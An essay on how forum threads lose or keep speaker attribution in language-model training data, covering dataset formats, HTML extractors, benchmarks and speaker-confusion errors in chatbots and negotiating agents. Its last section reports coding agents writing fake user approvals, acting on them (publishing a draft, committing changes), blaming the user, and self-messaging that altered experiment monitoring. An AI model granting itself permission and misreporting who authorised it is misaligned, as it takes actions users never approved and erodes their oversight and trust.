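A model trained on many such dialogues might learn that people often reverse themselves between turns, which would make its persona less consistent. This is a guess about DialoGPT, because nobody compared it with a version trained on labelled turns. Zhang and colleagues asked judges to rank replies to 2,000 test posts for relevance, informativeness and how human they seemed, but a reply can do well on all three while contradicting something the same speaker said earlier.

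### Four treatments in one corpus

General training sets began to include large amounts of forum text around this time. *The Pile*, by Gao, Biderman and colleagues, combines 22 collections of text and handles conversations differently in almost every one.

Their treatment of Hacker News is the most careful. They decided against using every path, because the results would be full of near-duplicates, and against using one path per story, because that would lose a large part of the comments. Instead they made one chain for each comment that answers the story directly. From there the program moves to whichever reply has the most direct replies of its own, and repeats this until it reaches a comment that nobody answered. Each comment keeps its author's name. The bridge thread would look roughly like this:

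```
The old bridge
Ana
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.
----
Ben
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
~~~
Cy
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
----
Dee
I think you are right.
```

A comment below a row of tildes answers the comment above it, and a comment below a row of dashes answers the story. Every comment that is kept therefore has both its speaker and its target, so it is clear that Dee agrees with Ana. However, the format drops side branches. If Ben's post got two replies and each of those got two more, the chain would keep only three of the seven comments in Ben's branch.

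Gao and colleagues took questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to three well-rated answers to each. They put "Q:" or "A:" in front of each post and left out all other information, including usernames. A reader can tell the question from the answers but can't tell whether someone answered their own question or whether the same person answered two questions.

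For the Ubuntu chat channels, Gao and colleagues joined each week of a channel's log into one text and did not try to separate the conversations. They also deleted timestamps and system messages, including those that announce a change of nickname. If Ana changes her nickname on Tuesday, her later messages seem to come from someone else. At the conversion rate they give, the average text is about 204,000 tokens long. The GPT-3 models they tested could read 2,048 tokens at once, about 1% of that, so the question that prompted an answer could easily be outside the text the model could read. The average Hacker News text is about 1,300 tokens, short enough to fit.

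Gao and colleagues extracted the body of each Enron email, but the sender's name is normally in the header. When Outlook pasted an older message under a reply, however, it put the older sender's details in the body. The extracted text can therefore name the person quoted but not the person replying, unless they signed their message. A model that attributes unlabelled words to the nearest name will then credit the reply to the person quoted.

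The Pile contains some conversations with full attribution, some that give only the speakers' roles, some that name the speakers but not whom they are replying to, and some that put names mainly on quotations. Gao and colleagues tested how well models predicted text from each source, but they did not compare these formats on the same threads.

### A format with the quotations written in

Flashback, a large Swedish forum, shows posts in date order with no reply tree, so people usually quote the post they are answering to avoid confusion. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, decided that these quotations carried too much context to lose and wrote them into the training text. Each text starts with the section of the forum and the title of the thread. Then comes the poster's name, the word "Citat" (Swedish for "quote") with the name of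 the person quoted, the quoted words and finally the reply. In English, the start of the bridge thread would be:

```
Society > Roads and bridges
The old bridge

[Ana]:
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

[Ben]:
Quote: [Ana]
    The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

This is close to ideal for attribution because the poster and the person quoted are both named, and the indent shows where Ana's words stop. The one published training example has a single level of quotation, so it doesn't show what happened to a nested quote such as Ana's sentence inside Cy's post.

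The weakness was that a text could hold at most 400 tokens, so the program cut longer threads into pieces. The dump had 55,085,242 posts in 1,956,463 threads, an average of 28 posts per thread, and came to 23.5 gigabytes, or about 430 bytes per post. If a token is about four bytes, a piece holds fewer than four posts on average. A post near the start of a piece may well quote something from the piece before. The quote still includes the name and the words, which is an advantage over a format that relies on the original being nearby.

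Even so, Norlund and Stenbom found that their model often failed to quote earlier posts correctly. They don't say whether it got the words or the name wrong. Cutting threads into pieces may be part of the cause. Whenever a quotation's source was in an earlier piece, the model was trained to produce quoted words it couldn't copy, and a model that learns to do this will invent quotations. The model was also small by later standards, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so its failure is weak evidence against the format.

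Norlund and Stenbom replaced the last post in each of 120 threads with one written by the model, and asked people to judge the replacements alongside the originals. Because of the faulty quotations, they stopped the model from quoting and removed quotations from the human posts as well. Judges found nothing to suggest a machine in 68% of the model's posts and 95% of the human ones, and thought that 48% of the model's posts and 83% of the human ones added information. The study was a small pilot, and because the model could not quote, it did not show whether the explicit quotations had taught the model who said what.

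### Single posts against whole threads

The developers of OPT, a large language model from 2022, used a much blunter method for Reddit. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that they kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the data by 66%. In the bridge thread, they would have kept the comments by Ana, Ben and Cy and dropped Dee's. They also used the Hacker News part of The Pile, which has one chain per top-level comment, so OPT was trained on two forums with different rules for which comments to drop. They left out several other parts of The Pile, including the Ubuntu logs and the Enron email, because training became unstable.

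Dolma itself is an open training set of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, and its builders did something rare. Before choosing a format for Reddit, they tried three and measured the results:

- Single posts, with every opening post and every comment as a separate text.
- Partial threads, with comments from the same thread joined into a dialogue up to a maximum depth, and the opening post kept as a separate text.
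- Full threads, with the opening post and all its comments in one text, indented like computer code to show which comment answers which.

For each format, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. All the models had the same design and training settings, so differences in the results should come from the data. Each model could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, so it would get a long full thread only in pieces.

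Single posts gave the best test results. Soldaini and colleagues published the scores as curves over the course of training, without giving numbers in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They hypothesize that joining posts together adds artificial formatting, which may interfere with learning, and that it may also bring in undesirable material, such as short and repeated comments. They left the search for a better forum format to later work.

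Under the second explanation, short comments can count against the threaded formats only if the single-post version had already excluded them, because the same comments exist whether or not they are joined into threads. The final Dolma data excludes comments under 500 characters and opening posts under 400, which would remove every post in the bridge thread. If these filters were applied before the comparison in one format but not the others, the three models' training data differed in content as well as layout, and the result is weaker evidence about layout than it appears. The published description does not specify whether this happened or whether the threaded versions included usernames. Threads with indents but no names would be a poor test of whether speaker information helps.

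None of the measures tests who said what. Soldaini and colleagues plot six sets of questions for this comparison:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation of a situation |
| PIQA | Choose a practical way to do something |
| ARC (easy set) | Answer science questions |
| SciQ | Answer science questions |
| OpenBookQA | Answer questions that combine a known fact with reasoning |
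| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to |

WinoGrande comes closest to testing speaker tracking, since working out who "he" or "she" refers to is somewhat like working out who is speaking. But its problems are only about a sentence long and contain no posts, replies or quotations. The comparison also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on 11 collections, some of them from forums and social media, including 4chan, Gab and a group of masculinist forums. Perplexity could reflect speaker tracking if the test texts were labelled threads, but a general score would still combine it with the effects of vocabulary, spelling and topic.

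The result is good evidence that a small model learns more general knowledge and common sense from single Reddit posts, but it is not evidence about attribution either way. Because of this result, Dolma used single posts for all of its Reddit data, about 377 million texts and 3% of its tokens.

If Ben's post had been long enough to keep, its text in that format would be "The old bridge is safe" behind a greater-than sign, followed by Ben's denial. Neither sentence would have a name on it, as in the version of the thread without names, but neither would be attributed to the wrong speaker as long as the quote mark survived. Apart from quotations, each text has a single author, like the articles in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. A model trained on such texts therefore gets plenty of practice at identifying one writer from a long passage but hardly any at detecting a change of writer.

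The vote filter has a similar effect. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are more common deep in a discussion. The filter would probably remove Cy's correction, which is two levels down, but might keep Ben's outdated warning. Dolma records the thread each post came from, so a researcher could regroup the surviving posts. But that record is stored separately from the text, so the model isn't trained on it.

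### Names and privacy

Forum users could reasonably object to datasets that keep their usernames. Many post about their health or their employer under a name they use elsewhere, and language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. Soldaini and colleagues add that many people choose to post anonymously, so even trying to infer who wrote something can be ethically fraught. Norlund and Stenbom replaced the usernames in their printed examples with "user1", "user2" and so on, but they don't say whether they did the same in the training data.

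Privacy filters can damage attribution without touching a username. In web pages with up to five email addresses, phone numbers or internet addresses, Dolma's builders replaced each one with a placeholder for its type. Every email address became the same placeholder. Now imagine the bridge thread on a mailing list whose attribution lines give only addresses. Cy's post would come out like this:

```
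(email address) wrote:
> (email address) wrote:
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
```

Ana and Ben now read as one person who says the bridge is safe and then says it isn't. Soldaini and colleagues removed any page with six or more such items, so a longer thread of this kind would be lost. Masking affected 0.02% of the web pages, and whether they masked or deleted made no difference to their test scores. They expected this because so few pages were involved, and the tests would not have detected a merged speaker anyway.

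Numbering the participants avoids the merger. Give each person a number when they first appear in the thread, and use it wherever their name occurs:

```
user3, replying to user2
user2 wrote:
> user1 wrote:
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
```

"StarCoder: may the source be with you!" (2023) describes a model for writing code, trained partly on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The paper replaces usernames in these discussions with participant numbers, so readers can still follow who said what. It also removes the text that email programs add when someone answers by email. This text often includes a copy of the comment being answered, which is already in the thread, so removing it loses little context and prevents the quotation from being mistaken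 for the replier's own words.

A dataset that replaces usernames with numbered labels has to replace them in the text of the posts too. If Ben's label is "user2" but Cy writes "Ben is out of date", a model can't connect the two, and the post still reveals Ben's name. People often name each other in some forums, such as the Ubuntu help channel. A program can search each thread for its participants' names, but it will miss nicknames and misspellings, and it will wrongly replace ordinary words that match a username, such as "bridge".

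Numbering also hides which posts in different threads come from the same person. The "user1" who trusts the old bridge has no connection to the "user1" who asks about tax in another thread, and a model can't learn that Ana has defended the bridge for ten years. For most posters, this is intended. But when a public figure posts, such as the author of a program explaining a decision on Hacker News, a model trained on numbered threads may learn the explanation without learning who gave it. A dataset could instead give each person one invented name across the whole forum. That would keep their opinions together, but it would also build a profile of them, and a single post that revealed their identity could link them to everything else they wrote there.

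Numbering the speakers doesn't make them truly anonymous. Ana's neighbours may recognise her from the detail that she drives a van over the bridge every week, and anyone who searches for her sentence online may find the original page with her name on it. But numbering does stop a model from learning a direct link between her username and her words, without making Ben's words look like hers.

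## What web scraping removes from forum pages, 2019 to now

A dataset builder can number the speakers in a thread only if the data includes their names. For Reddit, Hacker News and GitHub, builders can start from the site's own records, but most forums don't publish any. Threads from those forums reach training sets as web pages, usually through Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of pages. The HTML of each page, the code that tells a browser what to display, mixes the posts with menus, adverts and buttons. A program picks out the main text and discards the rest. This step, called text extraction, can remove names, quote marks and whole posts before anyone chooses a format for the thread.

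OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on WebText, a collection of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected links posted on Reddit up to December 2017 that had a score of at least three. Many of these links led to forum threads. OpenAI's extraction software included Newspaper, a tool designed to extract the main text of news articles. On a forum page, it often extracted a single post and discarded the others. OpenAI has released 250,000 WebText documents, so anyone can look for these fragments.

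A later length filter can make the damage worse. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), a public imitation of WebText, also used Newspaper and then deleted every document with fewer than 128 tokens. A thread of a hundred short posts would easily pass this filter, but if Newspaper keeps only one of those posts, the filter deletes the whole thread. OpenAI seems to have ended up with single posts by accident, whereas Dolma's builders chose them after a test.

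GPT-3, released in 2020, seems to have had the same problem to some extent. Its training data can't have contained only single posts, though, because it could write a fairly plausible discussion among several participants, with a username and date above each comment.

### How an extractor picks the main text

HTML puts boxes inside boxes. A simple forum page might have this structure:

```
thread
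    post
        user box: Ana, Member, joined 2014, 1,204 posts
        post body
            paragraph: The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.
    post
        user box: Ben, Member, joined 2019, 87 posts
        post body
            paragraph: It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

Many extractors find the main text by scoring the HTML elements that make up a page. *Finding the main content*, part of the documentation for the turbohtml programming library, explains a version of this method, which was made popular by Readability, Mozilla's tool for decluttering web pages. The program ignores any paragraph shorter than 25 characters. Each remaining paragraph earns one point, plus one for each comma, because commas are an easily counted sign of real sentences. The program adds these points to the elements around the paragraph, then selects the element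 with the most points as the main text.

This works well for a news article, where all the paragraphs sit in the same box and their points add up. On a forum page, each post has its own box. turbohtml scores only a paragraph's parent and grandparent, which in the layout above are the post body and the post. The thread's box is one level further out, so it gets no score, and turbohtml can select only a single post.

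In the bridge thread, Dee's post has 22 characters and scores zero. The other three posts score one point each for their paragraphs and none for commas. If Ben had written "It is not, because the inspectors found rust in two cables", the comma would have given his post the highest score, and the tool could have extracted only that post, without the claim it denies. Some tools then add neighbouring posts that also score well, which can restore other long posts but not Dee's.

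Extractors may also remove forum posts because of how the boxes on a page are named. Web designers name these boxes so that they can style them, and extractors such as ai-research-agent's *extract-content-readability* use the names as evidence of which text to keep. On a news site, a box named "comment" holds readers' remarks below the article. turbohtml's *Extract the main article* groups comments with navigation and advertising as material to remove. On a forum, a box with the same name may hold the posts themselves.

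The user box looks like clutter by almost any rule. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how jusText, another popular tool, cuts a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its share of link text, and its number of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"). Ana's user box has the same features as a menu, since it is short, contains no stop words, and probably links her name to her profile.

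A filter that requires a minimum share of stop words can delete the line that attributes a quotation. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, the documentation for part of a corpus-building program, lists a default minimum of 32%. If Ben's forum post quotes Ana, applying that threshold line by line would delete "Ana wrote:", which has no stop words, but keep her sentence "The old bridge is safe", where two of the five words are stop words. Ana's sentence would then stay in Ben's post without her name.

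### Which training sets use which extractor

Li and colleagues list the methods behind the best-known open collections of web text:

| Extraction method | Training sets |
|---|---|
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
| Resiliparse | DCLM |
| jusText | Nemotron-CC |
| Common Crawl's own text files | C4, RedPajama, Dolma |

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, disagree about Dolma and say that its builders used Resiliparse.

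Common Crawl's text files are the crudest option, since they keep far more of the page, menus included. That is good for names and bad for quotations. A web forum usually shows a quotation in a box, and plain text has no boxes, so Ben's post might come out like this:

```
Home Forums Log in
Ben
Member, joined 2019, 87 posts
Ana wrote:
The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
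Like Reply Report
```

Ben's name remains, but nothing marks where Ana's words end. The more selective tools would remove the first and last lines, and quite possibly Ben's name too.

The choice of extractor also affects which forums get into the training set. Li and colleagues ran the same crawled pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied DCLM's quality filters to each result. Only 39% of the pages that survived with any extractor survived with more than one. On about 27% of websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor supplied at least 60% of those pages. A forum could therefore be prominent in one training set and almost missing from another built from the same crawl.

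Li and colleagues recommend pooling the pages that survive under any of the three, which produced up to 71% more text without lowering scores on standard tests. When several versions of a page survive, the pooled set keeps only one. Pooling recovers more threads, but it could leave one thread with its usernames and another from the same forum without them.

### How much of a forum page survives

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared 13 extractors on modern web pages, sorted into seven types. The full collection has 2,008 pages, including 164 from forums that run on a variety of software. For each page, a language model drafted a reference text containing everything an extractor should keep. Further model passes and one human reviewer corrected it. The score is F1, calculated here on words instead of reply links. These are the results for the six systems that Foley broke down by page type, on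 the 1,497 pages set aside for development:

| Extractor | Articles | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.928 | 0.794 |
| rs-trafilatura | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Resiliparse | 0.871 | 0.758 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.880 | 0.589 |
| Trafilatura | 0.924 | 0.575 |
| dom-smoothie | 0.903 | 0.520 |

Trafilatura extracts text very well from articles but poorly from forums. For comparison, an extractor that kept Ana's post and dropped the other three would score 0.53 on the new text of the bridge thread. Trafilatura's average may combine threads it kept whole with threads it lost completely. Foley blames the low forum scores on systems that treat page elements with comment-related names as clutter.

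Foley built rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these same pages, so its score deserves some suspicion. He also rechecked the reference text wherever the best system scored badly, which may have favoured his own system. On 511 pages not used for tuning, rs-trafilatura still came first overall, but Foley gives no separate forum scores for them. He built neither Trafilatura nor Resiliparse, so his stake in rs-trafilatura does little to explain the gap between them. The development set had only 113 forum pages, enough to establish that gap but not to rank the top three systems.

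Trafilatura's developers have made few claims about how well it handles forums. Barbaresi (2021), who introduced the tool, lists main text, comments and metadata as separate things it can extract. Trafilatura's *Evaluation* reports an F1 of 0.909 on 750 documents, mostly news and blogs, but the test excluded comments and metadata. The text that extractors were supposed to remove in the test included information about authors. The developers say they still have to evaluate comment extraction.

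Ma and colleagues built a larger benchmark, WebMainBench, with 7,887 pages. They drew 90% at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. One person marked the main content of each page, a second corrected the marks, and a senior inspector settled disagreements. The score is based on shared five-word sequences, so it partly reflects word order, unlike WCXB's score. On pages with conversational content, Trafilatura scored 0.575, Resiliparse 0.535 and the group's own MinerU-HTML 0.767.

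Resiliparse falls behind Trafilatura here, unlike in Foley's benchmark, probably because "conversational" covers any page with user-generated content, including comment sections. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, sorts a slightly revised set of pages into narrower categories. Resiliparse led on forums, 0.716 to 0.592, which agrees with Foley, and Trafilatura led on comment sections, 0.540 to 0.483. Resiliparse has a setting that counts comment sections as main content, which may help it on forums but evidently isn't enough on pages that consist of comments.

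MinerU-HTML splits a page into blocks and uses a small language model to label each one "main" or "other", rather than awarding points. Liu and colleagues' newer version, Dripper, scored 0.854 on conversational pages. Replacing it with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the score to 0.950. By this measure, strong models can already separate posts from clutter very well.

### A high score can mean that the names are gone

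Neither benchmark tests whether the right person gets the right words. Take the first two posts of the bridge thread and swap the names:

```
Ben
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

Ana
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

WCXB compares bags of words, counting how often each word occurs and ignoring the order. The swapped version contains exactly the same words as the original, so it gets a perfect score. Foley also checks whether certain short phrases appear in the output, but a phrase from inside a post, such as "found rust in two cables", is still there after the swap.

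WebMainBench treats names differently, because its reference text leaves them out. Ma and colleagues told annotators to keep what people had written and to exclude automatically generated information, with usernames and timestamps as examples. An extractor that keeps a username therefore loses points for it. Foley doesn't specify whether the WCXB reference text includes usernames on forum pages. If it does, the two methods would score the exchange between Ana and Ben as follows, counting only words:

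| Extracted text | WCXB method | WebMainBench method |
|---|---|---|
| Right names | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Names swapped | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| No names | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Each method gives right and wrong names the same score. The WCXB method even scores wrong names higher than no names, although Xu and colleagues found that wrong labels harmed a model far more than missing ones. The WebMainBench penalty is large here because the posts are very short. In a long thread of 100-word posts it would be less than 0.05, but it would still give developers a reason to remove names.

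WebMainBench preserves quote marks slightly better than WCXB. Its annotators mark HTML elements, which a program then converts to Markdown, so a quotation can have a greater-than sign if the forum used the standard HTML element for quotations. WCXB's reference text has no formatting and its scoring program discards punctuation, so marking where a quotation ends does not improve an extractor's score.

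The extractor's training data reflects the same preference as the test. To train Dripper, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label about 986,000 pages. For forums, they told it to include all text written by users, including quotations, and to exclude usernames and timestamps. A better model following these instructions will remove names more reliably.

The results could still be uneven, because Dripper has to keep or drop each block as a whole. If "Ana wrote:" shares a block with the sentence Ben quoted, it may survive while every poster's name is removed. Ana would then be the only person named on the page, and a model might credit her with Ben's reply. Dripper also deletes some material before the language model processes the page, including elements whose names contain the word "header", so a forum that puts the poster's name in a box called "post-header" would lose the name. It also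 deletes "aside" elements, which usually hold sidebars. Discourse, a popular forum program, uses them for quotations, so Ana's sentence could vanish from Ben's post. Her words wouldn't be credited to him, but the text would no longer show what his "It is not" was denying.

Mistakes like these can spread across a whole forum. Running a language model on every page of Common Crawl would cost far too much, so Ma and colleagues group pages that share a layout, run the model on one page from each group, and turn its decisions into simple rules for the rest. Only 0.4% of pages need the model. Most of a forum's threads share one layout, so a single decision about a user box can remove or preserve the names in thousands of threads.

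Extracting text from forum pages does not require removing the names. Bevendorff (2023) pointed out that "main content" has no clear-cut definition, and people who study forums define it differently. In *English Dataset for Automatic Forum Extraction*, Sido, Konopík and Pražák define a post as a username, a date, a text and any quotations. Their dataset contains at least 500 pages from each of 79 websites, and they trained simple programs on it as a baseline.

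### Whether better extraction makes a better model

Ma and colleagues tested how the choice of text extractor affects a language model's performance. They processed the same two Common Crawl snapshots with Trafilatura and with MinerU-HTML, applied the same filters to both versions, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each, using about 62 billion tokens. The MinerU-HTML model averaged 50.82% over 13 standard tests, and the Trafilatura model averaged 49.74%.

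The gain is evidence that extraction matters, but not strong evidence of how much. Ma and colleagues measured both models at 15 points. The Trafilatura model was very slightly ahead at one of them, and the average gap over all 15 was about 0.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues, who used a different set of tests, trained small models three times each on Resiliparse and Trafilatura text. Scores from repeated runs with the same extractor had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points, while the two extractors' averages differed by 0.3 points.

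Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't measure how much speaker information helps a model. MinerU-HTML's documents were 16% longer on average, so the model was trained on text that Trafilatura had dropped. They also preserved far more code, formulas and tables. On a scale where 1 means a perfect copy, MinerU-HTML scored 0.91 for code blocks and Trafilatura scored 0.13. More complete forum threads may have contributed to the gain, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure their effect separately.

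The tests also measure speaker attribution poorly. General knowledge scores improved most, by 1.93 points, against 0.49 for reasoning and 0.35 for reading comprehension. CoQA is the closest of the 13 tests to a conversation, but it consists of questions and answers about a passage and doesn't test who said what. Usernames are an especially unlikely cause of the gain, because MinerU-HTML was trained using a definition of main content that excludes them.

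## Models that confuse themselves with other speakers, 2020 to now

A chatbot can also confuse itself with the other speakers in a conversation. For example, a chatbot playing Ben might bring up its own van two turns after Ana mentions driving one over the old bridge. Dialogue models trained on Reddit regularly made this mistake, as one might expect if they had learned from threads without speaker labels. Newer systems still make it, and missing labels are only one of several possible causes.

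### Playing the wrong character

In 2020, Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. In *Am I Me or You?* (2021), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues finetuned a 2.7-billion-parameter version on about 8,500 dialogues from a fantasy role-playing game, where each player has a character such as a thief or a mermaid. The model received both characters' names and descriptions of its own character and the place. Its only task was to converse in character.

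In one conversation, the model played a kitchen helper asking a hunter for meat. When the hunter named a price, the model replied that it had no money and was "just a poor hunter trying to make a living." It gave "hunter" a probability of 0.39 at that point in the sentence, and "helper" only 0.12.

People held about 100 conversations with the model and marked 6.45% of its replies as showing a mistaken identity, compared with 1.34% of replies by human players. At least one such mistake appeared in 35% of the model's conversations and 5% of the human players'. If mistakes were independent, the chance of the model making at least one in n replies would be 1 − (1 − 0.0645)^n, which is 37% for seven replies.

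Shuster and colleagues sorted a small sample of the model's mistakes and found that in 58% of them it treated its partner as its own character rather than taking on the partner's identity, as if the chatbot playing Ben had greeted Ana as "Ben". A second system, which picked its replies from lines that human players had written, also got identities wrong in 6.14% of replies, so the problem didn't come only from composing text word by word.

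Human judges are slow, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which character would say a given line. From the line alone, it chose correctly between the two speakers 60.3% of the time, not much better than chance. Given four earlier turns as well, it reached 87.4%. Sometimes a single name was enough to identify the speaker. For a line that begins "Hey there Mermaid!", the classifier's confidence that the sea witch was speaking rose from 55% after two words to 99.8% after the third.

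"Role-playing accuracy" is the share of a model's replies that this classifier assigns to the model's own character. BlenderBot scored 87.6% and human players scored 92.7%. People fall short of 100% partly because many lines, such as greetings, would suit either character.

### What helped BlenderBot and what did not

| Version | Replies with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
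|---|---|---|
| Original model, reading the last 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Longer context of 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Training against out-of-character words | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Longer context, with training to name the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Classifier picks the best of several replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Extra attention to the character profile | 4.82% | 28.4% |
| Longer context and extra attention to the profile | 4.00% | 23.8% |
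| Extra attention to the profile, and classifier picks | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| Human players | 1.34% | 5% |

The original model could read only the last 128 tokens, so it soon lost the description of its character. A version with a context long enough to hold everything still made the mistakes, even with all the information available. It made them slightly more often than the original, though with about 100 conversations per version the increase could be chance.

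The most effective change was an extra step in the network that, for every token the model wrote, attended only to the character's description and the two names. Shuster and colleagues compared the original and modified models' attention in one example. The original model spread its attention over the whole conversation, with almost none on the characters' names, while the modified model concentrated on the recent dialogue and then on the names. Adding the classifier brought the rate of mistakes to about 65% below the original model's.

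The best version scored 95.2% for role-playing accuracy, above the human score, but this was measured by the same kind of classifier that had chosen its replies. Human judgements are a fairer test, and they showed that it still made mistakes in almost three times as many conversations as people did.

After BlenderBot was trained to identify the speaker, it picked the right character from 427 candidates 87.4% of the time, but judges found more mistaken identities in its replies than before the training. A model that passes a speaker-identification test may therefore still have poor persona consistency. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, by contrast, the network's internal estimate of the author influenced what it wrote.

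Finetuning on thousands of dialogues with named characters did not remove the mistakes. Shuster and colleagues didn't change the Reddit text in any of these comparisons, so their results can't show whether adding speaker labels to it would have prevented the mistakes.

### Customers that start to sound like sellers

Later models follow instructions far better than BlenderBot did, and companies have begun to let them negotiate with each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between two agents, models that can use tools and act on someone's behalf. One agent played a customer and the other a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own instructions and saw only the other's messages.

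In one example, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted without objecting. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "echoing" for when an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. Echoing is easy to miss because the deal still goes through. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those.

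The researchers collected more than 2,500 conversations and had another model, GPT-4o, check each one for whether either agent had slipped out of its role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened. Human reviewers checked 150 conversations, half with echoing and half without, and agreed with 91.1% of GPT-4o's verdicts. That is enough agreement to trust the high echoing rates, but the lowest rates could easily be due to GPT-4o's mistakes.

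The rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on what was for sale, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o went from 17% with industrial supplies to 58% with cars. Two open models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, had similar rates of 11.5% and 9.1%, so size didn't explain the differences. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the models companies use now.

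Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7%). The amount of reasoning made no visible difference (32.7% at the low setting and 32.9% at the high one). Stronger instructions had mixed effects. As the customer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations when told that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

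Echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average, and the risk rose as conversations went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the models may lose track of their instructions as the text gets longer. But eight turns is short for models that can read whole books, and the conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average. Echoing therefore tended to start near the end, when both sides are going over the same price and room, and a customer repeating the terms sounds a lot like the seller who offered them. Separating the effects of length and negotiation stage would require padding the early turns with small talk and checking whether echoing came sooner in the negotiation.

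The most effective remedy was to make the agent state its role before every message. It filled in one field with a short description of who it was and a second field with its reply, and only the reply went to the other agent. In the bridge thread, the chatbot playing Ben would have to write something like this:

```
role: Ben, who thinks the bridge is unsafe
message: The inspectors found rust in two cables.
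```

With this format, echoing fell to about 9% among models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 33% average also included the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, but the researchers couldn't use the format with those models. The drop for the OpenAI and Anthropic models was considerable, but smaller than the difference between the two averages.

The role field is a speaker label that the model writes for itself. It puts the speaker's identity next to the words that depend on it, much as the extra attention to names did for BlenderBot. But the timing and form of an identity cue seem to matter. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns, and this disrupted the flow of the conversation.

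### An agent that answered for its user

The programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes a stranger case, in which Claude Code attributed its own message to him. Claude Code is Anthropic's software for letting its Claude models work on a user's computer. In January 2026 Dwyer asked it to preview an article and list the five worst typos. It listed them and then wrote, as if it were Dwyer: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it told him that he had written the message.

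In his other example, Claude had failed to find all the cheap flights he wanted and asked whether it should try again. It then answered as if it were him, saying that was enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

These anecdotes come from one user, so they don't show how often this happens, and Dwyer had met only two serious problems in months of risky use. Still, the consequences differ from those of echoing. An agent that confuses a buyer with a seller may get a poor price, while one that mistakes its own words for the user's can give itself permission to act.

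Dwyer returned to the subject in April in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). He thought the fault lay in the surrounding software, not the model. If the software had stored some of Claude's internal reasoning under the "user" role, Claude would have been correctly reading a false record when it told Dwyer that the message was his.

After the article spread on Hacker News, Dwyer added an update that casts doubt on this. Readers had seen similar behaviour with other models and in other programs, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed it mostly in very long conversations, close to the limit of what the model could read. A complaint on the forum of Cursor, a rival coding tool, is titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. Cursor can run models from several companies, including Anthropic, so this complaint weakens the case that Claude Code is at fault but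 doesn't rule out the model as the cause.

The wording of the false messages is another reason to suspect the model. "Please deploy" reads like a request from a user, and hardly like private reasoning about a task. Even if the software put the wrong role on it, the model must have written it first. A model that has learned to predict conversations can write either side of one. Normally it produces a control token at the end of its turn, and the software then waits for the user. Young reported on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that two versions of Claude had sent themselves messages beginning with "Human:" while monitoring experiments unattended, and had changed how they monitored the experiments in response.

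The model and the software could well both be at fault. A reader who replied to Young posted part of a session in which Claude had asked whether to save some changes. An automatic notice that a background task had finished then arrived where the user's answer should have been. Claude wrote the answer itself, "Yes, please commit", and began to act on it before the user stopped it.

Software had few good places to put such a notice. According to LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests to different models, Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was the first model to accept "system" messages in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's notices about background tasks to include a statement that no human has replied. The change is meant to stop the agent from acting on approvals it has made up.

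Software faults can change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive for a time because a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. But that bug appeared after Dwyer's January incidents, and the complaints about it concerned other problems.

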